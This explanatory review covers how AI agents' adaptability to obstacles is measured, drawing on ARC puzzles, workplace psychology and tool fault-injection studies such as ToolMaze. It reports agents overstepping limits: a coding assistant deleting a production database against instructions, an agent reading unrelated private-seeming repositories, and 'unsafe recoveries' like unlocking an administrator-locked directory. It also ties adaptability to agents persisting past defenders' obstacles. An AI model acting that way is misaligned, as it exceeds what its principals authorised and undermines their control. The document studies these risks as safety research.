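# Measuring how AI agents adapt to unanticipated obstacles

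## What adaptability is and why puzzle scores may miss it

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software that runs it, that acts in steps through tools such as a command line or a web browser. People increasingly give agents work without supervising each step, and agents doing this work meet obstacles they did not plan for, such as a broken tool, a moved web page or a login that stops working. Adaptability is the ability to notice such an obstacle, find its cause, change the plan and still complete the task. It makes agents more useful, but it also matters for safety, because an agent that is good at getting past accidental obstacles may also be good at getting past those that people put in its way on purpose.

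*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains adaptation with an example. A user asks an agent to analyse some data and save the result in a directory called /workspace. The directory is read-only, which the instruction did not mention, so the operating system refuses when the agent tries to save the file. Adapting to this involves four stages. The agent has to notice that the save failed by reading the output of its own command. It has to diagnose the failure, because a read-only directory needs a different fix from a full disk or a misspelt path. It has to revise the plan, perhaps by restoring write access. Finally, it has to complete the original task by saving the right file in the right place.

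An agent can fail at any of these stages, and the failures look the same from the outside because each ends with no file. Singh and colleagues read the step-by-step records of agents in changed environments and found that the agents often ran into evidence of the change without working out its cause. Weaker agents tended to repeat the approach that had just failed and then stop early.

An obstacle is a condition in the environment that makes the agent's current plan fail while the task stays the same. If the user changes her mind about what she wants, the agent needs a new goal, which is a different problem.

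*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent", even among the companies that sell agents. OpenAI describes "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. The definition above includes the software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, because it affects how well the agent can adapt. The harness supplies the model's tools, memory, prompts, retries and stopping rules. If it removes error messages from what the model sees, even a very capable model can't notice those errors. The harness can have a large effect on scores. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 98.6% at the same effort setting with one that preserved its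 reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### What a grid puzzle tests

ARC Prize, the foundation behind that comparison, also runs the two best-known static abstraction benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Such benchmarks test whether a solver can infer a rule from a few fixed examples, with no interaction. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid.

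*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) reproduces an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle whose rule is to shift every object one cell to the right, except for each object's bottom and right edges. A solver who spots the shift but misses the exception gets no credit, because the grid must match exactly. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but makes the rules harder. According to *Think Fast* (2026), these puzzles combine several transformations and apply them differently depending on context.

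*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes how ARC-AGI-2 is scored. Solvers get two attempts at each test grid, and the score is the share of test grids solved in each task, averaged over all tasks. There are 120 public evaluation tasks and another 240 that the organisers keep hidden. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that 407 volunteers made 13,405 attempts at puzzles during calibration. Of these attempts, 62% succeeded, with a median time of 2.2 minutes for a success, though many of the puzzles were not included in the final set.

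The best AI systems now score close to the maximum on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In ARC Prize's *Results*, with entries up to 20 November 2026, the top score on ARC-AGI-1 is 98.5%, shared by ten entries. The top score on ARC-AGI-2 is 95.8%, from OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The ten entries that tie on ARC-AGI-1 range from 89.2% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Their ARC-AGI-1 scores can't be used to tell which of them copes better with a read-only directory or any other obstacle.

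A harder puzzle set would fix that ceiling problem, but another problem would remain. The solver of a grid puzzle has all the evidence from the start, so it never has to look for information. A wrong first attempt does no harm if the second is right, whereas an agent's wrong first command may overwrite the user's data. The puzzle doesn't change while the solver works, so the solver never has to abandon a plan halfway. The foundation makes much the same point in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced its interactive games. It lists four components of what it calls agentic intelligence: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning with the ability to correct course. According to the paper, the earlier, static puzzles tested modelling.

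Very small specialised networks show how far the puzzles come apart from acting. ARC Prize gave its top 2025 paper award to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters and reaches about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) claims about 76% on the public tasks for a 75-million-parameter network trained from scratch on ARC data. Networks of this kind turn grids into grids. They have no tools, and nothing in their training taught them to handle a failed command. (Both do far worse on ARC-AGI-2, at about 8% and 17%.)

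Large models also may not infer the rules afresh. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained neither the numbering nor the benchmark's name. The foundation concludes that ARC data is well represented in the model, and believes that leading models have benefited from dense training on this type of puzzle, whether intended or not. If so, high scores partly reflect familiarity with the format.

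Puzzle scores could still rise and fall with adaptability, because diagnosing a broken environment also requires inferring a rule from a few examples. If three commands fail and two work, the agent has to work out what the three failures have in common. A model that is bad at this in coloured grids might well be bad at it in a terminal, though the puzzles leave out most of what happens before and after the inference.

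### Capability, reliability, robustness, propensity

Several other properties are easy to confuse with adaptability, and the term pass@1 helps to keep them apart. It means the share of tasks that an agent completes in a single attempt, which is how agent results are usually reported. ARC scores are pass@2 because two attempts are allowed on each grid. A second attempt is not a recovery, because an agent that restarts on a clean machine doesn't have to deal with the problems it caused the first time, as it would in a real system.

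General capability, which is how well an agent does across tasks when nothing unexpected happens, is different from adaptability, though the two often go together. Singh and colleagues measured pass@1 on ordinary command-line tasks and again after changing the environment so that a working plan no longer sufficed. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell only from 89.4% to 74.2%. The agent with the higher original score was therefore the less adaptable of the two. This one reversal doesn't show that more capable agents are generally less adaptable, since Mistral-Large-3 had the lowest score of the seven models both before and after the change.

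Lassiter and Bent use "reliability" narrowly, to mean getting the same result each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, call this consistency and treat it as one part of a broader reliability. They run each task several times, compute (2*p* − 1)² from the success rate *p*, and average over tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The agent that stops at every read-only directory is therefore perfectly reliable in the narrow sense. An adaptable agent might score lower if it improvises differently on each run. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary because they have more ways to solve a task.

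Robustness means that performance does not drop under disturbance. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by dividing accuracy with the disturbance by accuracy without it, and cap the ratio at 1. Adapting is one way to achieve a high ratio, but an agent can also do so without adapting. A harness that automatically repeats every failed request will get past a brief network fault without showing the model an error. The agent's plan may also never have depended on what broke. And an agent that solves 20% of tasks with or without the disturbance is fully robust by this measure, even though it fails most tasks. This may be why *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists recoverability separately, as something to evaluate in systems that act on an outside environment.

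Propensity is how often a system does something when it is free to, which is different from whether it can. None of the properties above determines it. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share.

In the read-only directory example, Singh and colleagues count an agent as having adapted if it restores write access and finishes the job. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents respond to ordinary errors such as missing files and denied permissions, lists changing access controls among the unsafe responses. Which classification fits depends on why the directory was read-only. Restoring access is competent work if somebody misconfigured the machine, but it is an unsafe recovery if an administrator locked the directory to protect its contents. An unsafe recovery gets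 round an obstacle through an action outside what the user or operator authorised. A test that checks only for the finished file cannot distinguish the two cases.

### From obstacles to dangerous autonomy

"Dangerous autonomy" here means the sustained pursuit of an unauthorised or harmful course of action despite obstacles, a definition that can be checked against events. The argument that adaptability bears on it is as follows.

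1. A sustained harmful course takes many steps, in systems that the agent does not fully control.
2. Over many steps, some of the agent's assumptions will turn out false, and people who notice the course will add obstacles of their own.
3. An agent that cannot get past obstacles will stall before it has gone far.
4. So dangerous autonomy requires adaptability.
5. Static puzzle scores leave out most of what adaptability consists of.
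6. So measures of adaptability should say more about dangerous autonomy than puzzle scores do.

The conclusion at step 4 gives only a necessary condition. A very low adaptability score would therefore be reassuring, but a high score would fit a good office assistant as well as a dangerous agent. Telling the two apart requires evidence about propensity.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, but the definition excludes a good deal of harm. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database against explicit instructions. This serious failure required no perseverance. Premise 3 is also weaker than it looks, because an agent can do damage while failing. In a trial run by Jha and colleagues, an agent looked for a text file that did not exist. It guessed at web addresses, then went through the site owner's public code repositories and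 read every text file there, including one that contained test questions about bioweapons. OpenAI blocked the account and campus security eventually became involved, even though the agent never overcame its obstacle.

The argument's main weakness is premise 2, because a harmful task may involve few new obstacles. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets past each obstacle with probability *r*, independently of the others. It then gets past all *k* obstacles in a course of action with probability *r* to the power *k*. With twenty obstacles, an agent with *r* = 0.9 succeeds 12% of the time and one with *r* = 0.99 succeeds 82% of the time, so success depends heavily on adaptability. With one obstacle, the figures are 90% and 99%, and adaptability matters little. Success then depends mainly on whether the agent has the knowledge to carry out the task and whether it sets out to do it.

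The obstacles may also be familiar. Models have read about thousands of expired passwords and request limits, and an agent can deal with one from memory. Tests that use only unfamiliar obstacles could make such an agent look safer than it is. The argument is strongest for courses of action that somebody is actively resisting, since a defender who responds keeps *k* growing and the obstacles unfamiliar.

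There is also a gap between steps 5 and 6. A test can leave out most of an activity and still predict who will be good at it. Employers use school exam results, for example, even though the exams contain very little of what people do at work. Whether puzzle scores are similar is a question of predictive validity, which is how well a score taken now forecasts the criterion, the real outcome that the measure is supposed to predict. To measure it, researchers rank agents by score, wait, and see whether the highly ranked ones later do better on the criterion. Resemblance between the test and the outcome is a reason to expect a good forecast, but the forecast still has to be checked.

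The candidates to compare with puzzle scores are injected faults, changed environments, held-out environments, unfamiliar interactive worlds, success on long tasks, and records of what agents did in real systems. Fault injection means deliberately making a tool or service fail during a test. Its natural measure is the recovery rate, the share of encountered obstacles after which the agent still reaches a correct result. A changed environment breaks an assumption behind a working plan but leaves the task solvable, a kind of change researchers call environmental novelty. Results are usually reported as an adaptation gap, which is the success rate on the original task minus the success rate on the changed version. A held-out environment is one that testers keep from developers and training data until the test. Performance on long tasks is commonly measured by the time horizon, the length of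 task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. All of these measures will tend to rise as models become more capable in general, so a candidate has to forecast better than both a puzzle score and a general capability score.

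## How psychologists measure adaptation in people at work

Long before software agents existed, employers wanted to know which job applicants would cope when the work changed. They could already test for general mental ability, and they wanted to know whether anything else would help predict this. Industrial psychologists have mostly either asked workers or supervisors how well someone adapts, or changed a task without warning and tracked how performance changed afterward.

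Psychologists usually call adaptation at work adaptive performance. *Individual adaptive performance in organizations* (Jundt, Shoss and Huang, 2015), a review of the field, connects it with "new or altered task demands". That is broader than getting past an obstacle, because a worker who moves to a different job also faces new demands.

### Eight dimensions from a thousand incidents

To find out what adapting at work consists of, Pulakos, Arad, Donovan and Plamondon (2000), in *Adaptability in the workplace*, analysed more than 1,000 critical incidents from 21 jobs. Critical incidents are short accounts of a particular situation on the job, what the worker did and how it turned out. They sorted the behaviour in these incidents into eight dimensions.

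| Dimension | What the worker does |
|---|---|
| Handling emergencies and crises | Reacts quickly and sensibly to danger |
| Handling work stress | Stays composed under a heavy load |
| Solving problems creatively | Finds a new approach when the usual ones fail |
| Dealing with uncertain and unpredictable situations | Acts without full information and changes plans when conditions change |
| Learning tasks, technologies and procedures | Picks up skills that the job newly requires |
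| Interpersonal adaptability | Adjusts to different colleagues and customers |
| Cultural adaptability | Works well among people with other customs |
| Physical adaptability | Copes with heat, noise or hard physical conditions |

An advantage of this method is that the categories come from things people did at work. However, people remember striking episodes best. A clerk who repairs a broken spreadsheet link has adapted, but nobody is likely to report it as a critical incident.

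In a second study, Pulakos and colleagues turned the dimensions into a questionnaire, the Job Adaptability Inventory, and used it in 24 jobs. They then ran factor analyses on the answers of more than a thousand respondents to find groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If the eight dimensions are real, there should be eight such groups. The questions did fall into eight groups, more or less as the incident study had suggested.

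People answering the inventory rate how much their job requires each kind of behaviour, so a good firefighter and a bad one should give much the same answers about emergencies. The eight groups therefore describe what jobs require, and don't show whether a person who is good at one kind of adapting is also good at the others.

The read-only directory from the previous section falls mainly under two dimensions, creative problem-solving and dealing with unpredictable situations. Cultural adaptability has at best a loose counterpart in a software agent, and physical adaptability has none. An employer could learn little about how someone deals with a broken tool from a score that added up all eight dimensions.

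### Asking supervisors, and asking the workers themselves

Predicting adaptive performance requires measuring people as well as jobs. Pulakos and colleagues (2002), in *Predicting Adaptive Performance*, studied 739 military personnel. They measured each person's past experience, interest and self-efficacy (confidence in one's own ability) on the same eight dimensions, and gave them more traditional cognitive and non-cognitive tests. Supervisors rated each person's adaptive job performance, and these ratings were the outcome to be predicted. The results again supported the eight-dimension model.

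This study was concurrent, with the predictors and the ratings collected at about the same time. It can show that the two are correlated, but it can't establish predictive validity. The result for experience is especially hard to interpret, because a person who has already adapted to many changes will report more experience and may also have earned a good rating for those adaptations.

Supervisors' ratings are an imperfect measure of adaptability because a supervisor sees only some of the occasions when a worker has to adapt, and one worker may have met far more obstacles than another. Supervisors also tend to let a general good impression of a worker influence every specific judgement, which psychologists call a halo effect. If that happens, a rating of adaptability partly measures overall competence, and a mental ability test that predicts overall competence will appear to predict adaptability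 too.

Ployhart and Bliese (2006), in *Individual Adaptability (I-ADAPT) Theory*, moved the focus from behaviour on the job to the person. They treat adaptability as a characteristic that varies between people and affects how they respond to many kinds of change. Their questionnaire uses the same eight dimensions. Respondents mark how far they agree with each of 55 statements about their own habits and abilities.

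This kind of questionnaire is cheap and can cover situations that would be hard to stage, but it's weak evidence of what someone will do. People who have never been in an emergency have to guess how they would behave in one, and job applicants have a reason to overrate themselves. Even honest respondents compare themselves with the people they know, so a moderately adaptable person in a rigid office may score higher than a very adaptable one in a chaotic start-up.

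Studies can also mislead when they take both the adaptability score and the performance score from the same person's answers. People who think well of themselves will tend to mark both high, so the scores will correlate even if neither has much to do with what happened. This objection is stronger for a language model, because its training text includes many examples of how adaptable employees describe themselves. It could complete the I-ADAPT questionnaire very well without ever having recovered from a failed command.

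### Changing the rules without warning

Social Science Space's *What is Performance Adaptation?* (2014) introduces a review in which Baard, Rench and Kozlowski built a taxonomy of this research. One of their distinctions is between studies that treat adaptation as something general that a person carries from task to task and studies that treat it as a change in performance on a particular task. Ratings and questionnaires mostly belong to the general approach. Task-change experiments belong to the task-specific approach and don't rely on people's opinions of themselves or others.

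*Adaptability to changing task contexts* (LePine, Colquitt and Erez, 2000) describes an experiment with 73 undergraduates. Each student made decisions on 75 problems during a three-hour computer simulation. The rules that determined the correct decision changed without warning after problem 25 and again after problem 50.

Suppose, for example, the task is to judge how dangerous an approaching aircraft is from its speed, height and size. During the first 25 problems, a student learns from feedback that speed matters most. The experimenter then changes the rule so that height matters most. The student starts making errors, though nothing about the aircraft looks unusual. She has to notice that her errors are more than bad luck, work out which clue now matters most, and stop relying on the old one. Her goal of judging the danger correctly stays the same throughout.

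This removes several of the difficulties with ratings. Every participant meets the same change at the same moment, and the researcher has a record of how each performed beforehand. Tiredness is also unlikely to explain a drop that begins exactly at problem 26, because it normally builds up gradually. But three hours with an arbitrary rule captures only a small part of working life. A nurse whose hospital changes its record system can draw on years of knowledge about what the records are for, whereas a student in the simulation has only the feedback to go on.

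Of the three characteristics (mental ability and the personality traits conscientiousness and openness to experience), only mental ability explained differences in performance before the changes. After the changes, the effects of these characteristics became significantly stronger. Students with higher mental ability and openness made better decisions. Surprisingly, so did those with lower conscientiousness.

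LePine later applied the design to 73 teams that faced an unforeseen change (*Team adaptation and postchange performance*, 2003). Teams whose members had higher mental ability, achievement and openness did better after the change. Teams whose members were less dependable, meaning less orderly and dutiful, also did better. A plausible explanation is that orderly people keep to a procedure after it has stopped working. The teams that did better had changed who did what, and LePine found that this reorganisation explained the links between the members' characteristics and performance.

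Of these experiments, *Adaptation of teams in response to unforeseen change* (LePine, 2005) comes closest to testing how people respond to a broken tool. Halfway through a three-hour session, a communications channel began to deteriorate, and 64 three-person teams had to rearrange their roles to keep working. Because the channel got worse gradually, a team could lose a good deal of performance before noticing. Teams with higher mental ability again tended to adapt better. Difficult goals helped teams whose members wanted to learn but hurt teams whose members mainly wanted to look good.

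### Separating the drop from the recovery

An average score before the change and another after it throw away most of what such an experiment records. Two people may have the same average afterwards although one fell a long way and recovered quickly, while the other fell a little and stayed there. Lang and Bliese (2009), in *General Mental Ability and Two Types of Adaptation to Unforeseen Change*, dealt with this by using a discontinuous growth model, which is a regression that allows a person's learning curve to break at the change. In its simplest form, the score *Y* of one person on one trial is

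*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁·*SA* + *b*₂·*TA* + *b*₃·*RA* + *e*

Here *b*₀ is the person's starting level and *e* is random error. *SA* (skill acquisition) counts practice trials before the change. *TA* (transition adaptation) switches from 0 to 1 at the change, so *b*₂ is the immediate gain or loss. *RA* (reacquisition adaptation) counts trials after the change, so *b*₃ is the rate of relearning. Researchers often add squared terms because learning curves flatten out.

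Take an invented person who does eight trials, with the change after the fourth.

| Trial | Score | *SA* | *TA* | *RA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 55 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 65 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 45 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 48 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 51 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 54 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The person starts at 50 and gains 5 points per trial before the change. On trial 5 the first two terms give 50 + 5 × 3 = 65, but the score is 45, so *b*₂ is −20. After that the person gains 3 points per trial, so *b*₃ is 3.

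The table holds *SA* at 3 after the change. A researcher could also let it continue through 4, 5, 6 and 7, which compares the person's scores with where the old learning curve was heading. *b*₂ then becomes −25, because the person would have reached 70 on trial 5 without the change. The relearning coefficient *b*₃ becomes −2, because the person now gains 3 points per trial, 2 fewer than the original 5. So one analysis gives a positive rate of relearning and the other a negative one for the same performance. Neither is wrong, but anyone comparing two studies has to check which analysis each one used.

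A second equation models why people differ. For the drop, it is *b*₂ = *c*₀ + *c*₁·*GMA* + *u*, where *GMA* is the person's general mental ability and *u* is everything else that affects the size of the drop. If *c*₁ is negative, people with higher mental ability have larger drops when the rules change.

### Does mental ability help people adapt?

Lang and Bliese found that people with higher mental ability suffered a larger immediate loss of performance when a complex decision-making task changed. They found no evidence that these people relearned the task at a different rate. These results look like the opposite of what LePine and colleagues had found.

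The studies disagree partly because they count different things as adapting. Suppose that when the rules change, Anna, who has high mental ability, falls from 80 to 60, and Ben, who has lower ability, falls from 50 to 35. A researcher who compares scores after the change will conclude that ability helps, because Anna is still well ahead. One who compares points lost will conclude that ability hurts, because Anna lost 20 and Ben lost 15. Anna also does better if the score after the change is divided by the score before it, as Rabanser and colleagues do for robustness in agents, because she kept 75% of her score and Ben kept 70%.

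Anna might lose more points because she had learned the old rules thoroughly, and much of that knowledge became useless. Ben had never mastered them, so he had less to lose.

This doesn't fully reconcile the studies. In the example, Anna's lead shrinks from 30 points to 25, but LePine and colleagues found that the effects of individual differences grew after the change. If higher-ability people fall further at first, their lead can grow only if they relearn faster, and Lang and Bliese found no sign of that. The tasks may have been too different to compare. Jundt (2009), in *Adaptability from a Process Perspective*, complains that research on adaptability pays little attention to the different ways a task can change. Reversing a practised rule makes old knowledge a hindrance, whereas most of it stays useful when a communications channel fails.

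The instructions may also matter. *General Mental Ability and Goal Type as Antecedents of Recurrent Adaptive Task Performance* proposes that the relationship between general mental ability and adaptive performance depends on the type of goal a person pursues, and that it may shift as people gain experience with unexpected changes. The paper draws on the idea of choking, or performing worse than expected.

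Other experiments mostly favour ability, though they are small. In *The effects of general mental ability and memory on adaptive transfer*, Frank and Kluge taught 33 engineering students to run a complex technical system in normal operation, then gave them a task two weeks later that the training had not covered. Students with higher mental ability handled it better. In *Individual Adaptation*, Rayne trained 69 college students on a computer simulation and found that mental ability predicted performance at various levels of workload. Rayne's result is less relevant to obstacles, because a heavier workload makes a task harder without necessarily making anyone's plan fail.

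Samples of this size give imprecise estimates of a correlation. If a study of 73 people finds a correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.50. With 33 people, it runs from about −0.05 to 0.58, so the true correlation could be zero.

Pooling results across studies would help with the small samples. The *stasielowicz2020 dataset* (2022) collects studies of mental ability and performance adaptation. It has 133 rows, with columns for the size and variance of each effect and for how each study measured adaptation. The last column is essential because an average that mixed performance levels after a change with performance losses at the change would depend on how many studies of each type happened to exist.

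### What carries over to software agents

The loss in performance when a task changes is harder to measure than the scores before and after the change. Psychologists define a score's reliability as the share of its variation that comes from real differences between people rather than noise. If the two scores have the same spread and the same reliability *ρ*, and correlate with each other at *r*, the reliability of the difference between them is (*ρ* − *r*)/(1 − *r*). With a good *ρ* of 0.8 and an *r* of 0.7, this is only 0.33, so two-thirds of the variation in people's losses would be noise.

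Psychologists can't easily fix this by repeating the test, since people who have seen the rules change once will watch for it the next time. Repeating a test is much easier with software agents because a tester can reset the machine and clear the agent's memory between runs, so the change is new to the agent every time. The tester can run the agent a hundred times on the original task and a hundred times on the changed one, and averaging over the runs removes most of the noise.

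Agents differ from people in other respects. It makes sense to speak of a person's adaptability because she is recognisably the same person months after a test, whereas an agent becomes a different test subject whenever its developer updates the model or somebody edits the harness. There are also far fewer agents to compare. Singh and colleagues tested seven models, and even a correlation of 0.7 across seven independent subjects would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.95. Models are not fully independent either, because many learn from overlapping data.

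The biggest difference is that the growth model assumes people improve with practice, while most agents start every run with the same fixed model and no memory of earlier runs. Their skill before the change comes from training that the tester never sees. Comparing success on original and changed tasks, as the adaptation gap does, therefore combines two of the quantities that Lang and Bliese separate. An agent that loses its way for forty steps and then recovers gets the same pass as one that was barely disturbed. To separate the two quantities, a tester could give the agent a series of similar tasks in one continuous session, change the environment partway through, and score each task in turn.

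## Experiments that inject faults into tools and services

LePine degraded a communications channel to see whether teams would reorganise, and engineers test software in a similar way. Netflix made the practice famous in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shut down the company's own servers while customers were using them. Servers fail anyway, and Netflix wanted to find weak points while its engineers were at work. The practice is now called chaos engineering, and *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) traces it to Chaos Monkey and related programs.

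A chaos experiment starts from a number that describes normal behaviour, such as how many videos customers start per second. Engineers inject a fault into one part of the system, leave a comparable part alone, and check whether the number differs between the two. For an AI agent, the number is usually the success rate on a set of tasks with working tools. The tester then runs the same tasks with a fault, such as a search tool that times out.

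A test of adaptability has to distinguish an agent that changed its plan from a harness that retried the same step. This distinction didn't matter to Netflix's customers, who only cared whether the film played.

### A layer between the agent and its tools

Testers rarely need to break the real tool, because they can more easily inject faults through a layer of software between it and the agent. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built such a layer, MCP-Injector, for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. To each side, the layer looks like the other. At each call, it reads the request, randomly selects a fault or none, applies it and writes a log entry.

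Suppose an agent asks a weather tool for the temperature in Beijing. A fault-injection layer between the agent and the tool can delay the reply by 30 seconds or withhold it entirely. It can return an error message without contacting the tool, or pass the request on and alter the answer, for instance by putting text where a number belongs or swapping one word for another. An error message is an explicit fault because it shows that something went wrong. A well-formed but wrong answer is an implicit fault, which the agent can notice only by checking whether the answer makes sense.

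The fault-injection layer might disturb the agent even when it injects no faults. Iannillo and colleagues therefore ran every task without the layer, with the layer passing everything through unchanged, and with the layer injecting faults. Results did not differ significantly between the first two conditions.

### ToolMaze and the faults that nobody announces

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark called ToolMaze so that they would know every correct way around each fault. They wrote 270 simulated tools with fixed outputs, then had language models chain these into 400 tasks. Each task is a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps joined by arrows that show which steps need the output of others, with no loops. They drew up each graph before the user's request, so they could list all the valid routes before any agent tried the task.

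For example, a user might ask an agent to email them Apple's share price in euros. One route is to fetch the price in dollars and convert it. Another is to use a single tool that returns the price in euros. If the currency converter breaks, the agent can still finish by the second route. A quarter of the ToolMaze tasks have only one route, and half have two on average. The most complex quarter have six on average and take about 11 steps.

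Each fault is either explicit or implicit, and either transient or permanent. A transient fault affects only the first call, so calling the tool again works. A permanent fault remains, so the agent has to find another way to do the task, or stop and report the problem if there is none. When several tools could do the same job, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first, so no agent avoids it by luck. Every model receives the same faulty reply on the same task.

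The prompt that generates the implicit faults specifies errors that common sense can detect without outside checking, such as a price of minus $50, Tokyo's weather in answer to a question about Beijing, or a confirmed booking with no booking number.

ToolMaze reports ordinary task success and also a recovery rate for each type of fault:

recovery rate = (runs that met the fault and recovered) ÷ (runs that met the fault)

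ToolMaze counts a run as recovered if the agent retried after a transient fault, took a valid alternative route, or stopped when the task had become impossible. The share of recovered runs therefore differs from the share of obstacles after which the agent still reaches a correct result, because an agent that retries the converter and then emails the wrong person counts as recovered. Zhu and colleagues also measure how inefficiently the agent recovers. The score is 0.5 if the agent uses eight calls when the shortest way to finish after the fault takes four, and 1 if the agent fails the task.

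The study tested nine models, each with an ordinary prompt and with a prompt warning that tools may fail or return unexpected data. The average recovery rates with the warning were as follows.

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Implicit | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Making a fault implicit lowers recovery by 53.8 percentage points for transient faults and 20.5 for permanent ones. The paper's abstract gives the average as "around 37%", meaning percentage points. Recovery fell from about 60% to about 23%, so agents lost more than three-fifths of their recoveries. Agents recovered from few permanent faults even when those faults were explicit, which left less room to fall, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that agents are better at spotting permanent faults.

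The warning made a large difference to some models, as their task success rates show.

| Model and prompt | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, transient | Implicit, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | – | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
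| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | – | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ordinary | 69.8% | 68.0% | 34.8% | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warned | – | 71.3% | 46.8% | 25.5% | 19.8% |

The warning raised the nine models' scores on a composite of success, recovery and cost by between 1.0 and 20.8 points, and the strongest models improved the most.

Some of this gain probably has little to do with adaptability. The ordinary prompt tells the agent to complete every sub-task, so an agent that kept trying may have been following its instructions. The warning adds that the agent should stop and report if a step proves impossible, which is what ToolMaze rewards on single-route tasks with a permanent fault. With the warning, Gemini's success rate on those tasks rose from 9% to 60% when the fault was explicit.

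That can't explain Gemini's rise from 6.8% to 43.3% on implicit transient faults, where the right response is to call the tool again. The model could evidently recognise a nonsensical answer, but usually didn't check for one until prompted. In the terms of the read-only directory example, it failed at noticing. The warning makes the fault less unexpected, which complicates measuring how agents handle the unexpected.

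Zhu and colleagues also claim that ordinary task success improves 3.66 times as fast with model size as fault tolerance does. They fitted straight lines to the results of six open-weight models, with size on a logarithmic scale. For each tenfold increase in parameters, success without faults rose by 17.85 points, which is 3.66 times the 4.88-point rise in the recovery rate.

Six models from several developers are a weak basis for such an exact figure, because the models also differ in their training. Only the Qwen3.5 family has two sizes of the same generation in the set, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. With the ordinary prompt, the larger model was barely better on success without faults (42.0% against 41.5%) or average recovery rate (29.6% against 29.5%). In the runs that accompanied the warning, it led by 6.5 points on success and 3.2 on recovery, a ratio of about 2. Recovery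 from implicit faults is also close to zero for most of these models, which lowers the slope for recovery. The data are consistent with the idea that size helps less with faults than with ordinary work, but they give little indication of how much less.

Another reason for caution about the rankings is that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the tasks and then took the top two places on the composite score with the warning. They may simply be the best models, but a model could also find tasks it wrote easier to read.

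### Why another test found most models near the ceiling

Rabanser and colleagues included a fault test in their reliability study, with much more reassuring results. They ran 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, then repeated the tasks with a 20% chance of a fault at each tool call. Most models scored close to the maximum of 1 on the accuracy ratio they use to measure robustness. Rewording the user's instructions produced larger differences between models than the tool faults did, which they call counterintuitive.

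The choice of models is unlikely to explain the disagreement with ToolMaze, because both studies tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the faults were different. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, 90% of faults were timeouts, server errors, request limits or refused connections. The other 10% were truncated, malformed or empty data. None were complete but false answers, the type of fault that caused the most trouble in ToolMaze.

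A retry was also enough to get past these faults, and the agent may not even have had to make it. The pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues publish for their fault injector contains its own loop of up to three retries, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the experiments followed this code, the share of calls in which the agent saw a fault was

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

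or about 2% instead of 20%. In a task with ten tool calls, the agent would then meet at least one fault in 19% of runs. Even an agent that gave up at the first sign of trouble would keep 81% of its accuracy. If every injected fault had reached it, the same agent would have kept only 11%.

The scores also have different denominators. The accuracy ratio averages over all runs, including those where nothing went wrong, whereas ToolMaze's recovery rate counts only runs that encountered the fault.

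When the accuracy ratio is applied to ToolMaze's results, it varies widely with the type of fault. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 97% of its fault-free success rate under explicit transient faults, the kind most similar to those of Rabanser and colleagues, but only 17% under implicit transient faults. The two studies therefore mostly agree where they overlap, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept only 64% even under explicit transient faults. A fault-robustness score near 1 means that brief, clearly labelled failures will seldom ruin a task, but it doesn't show that an agent can cope with a tool that returns wrong data.

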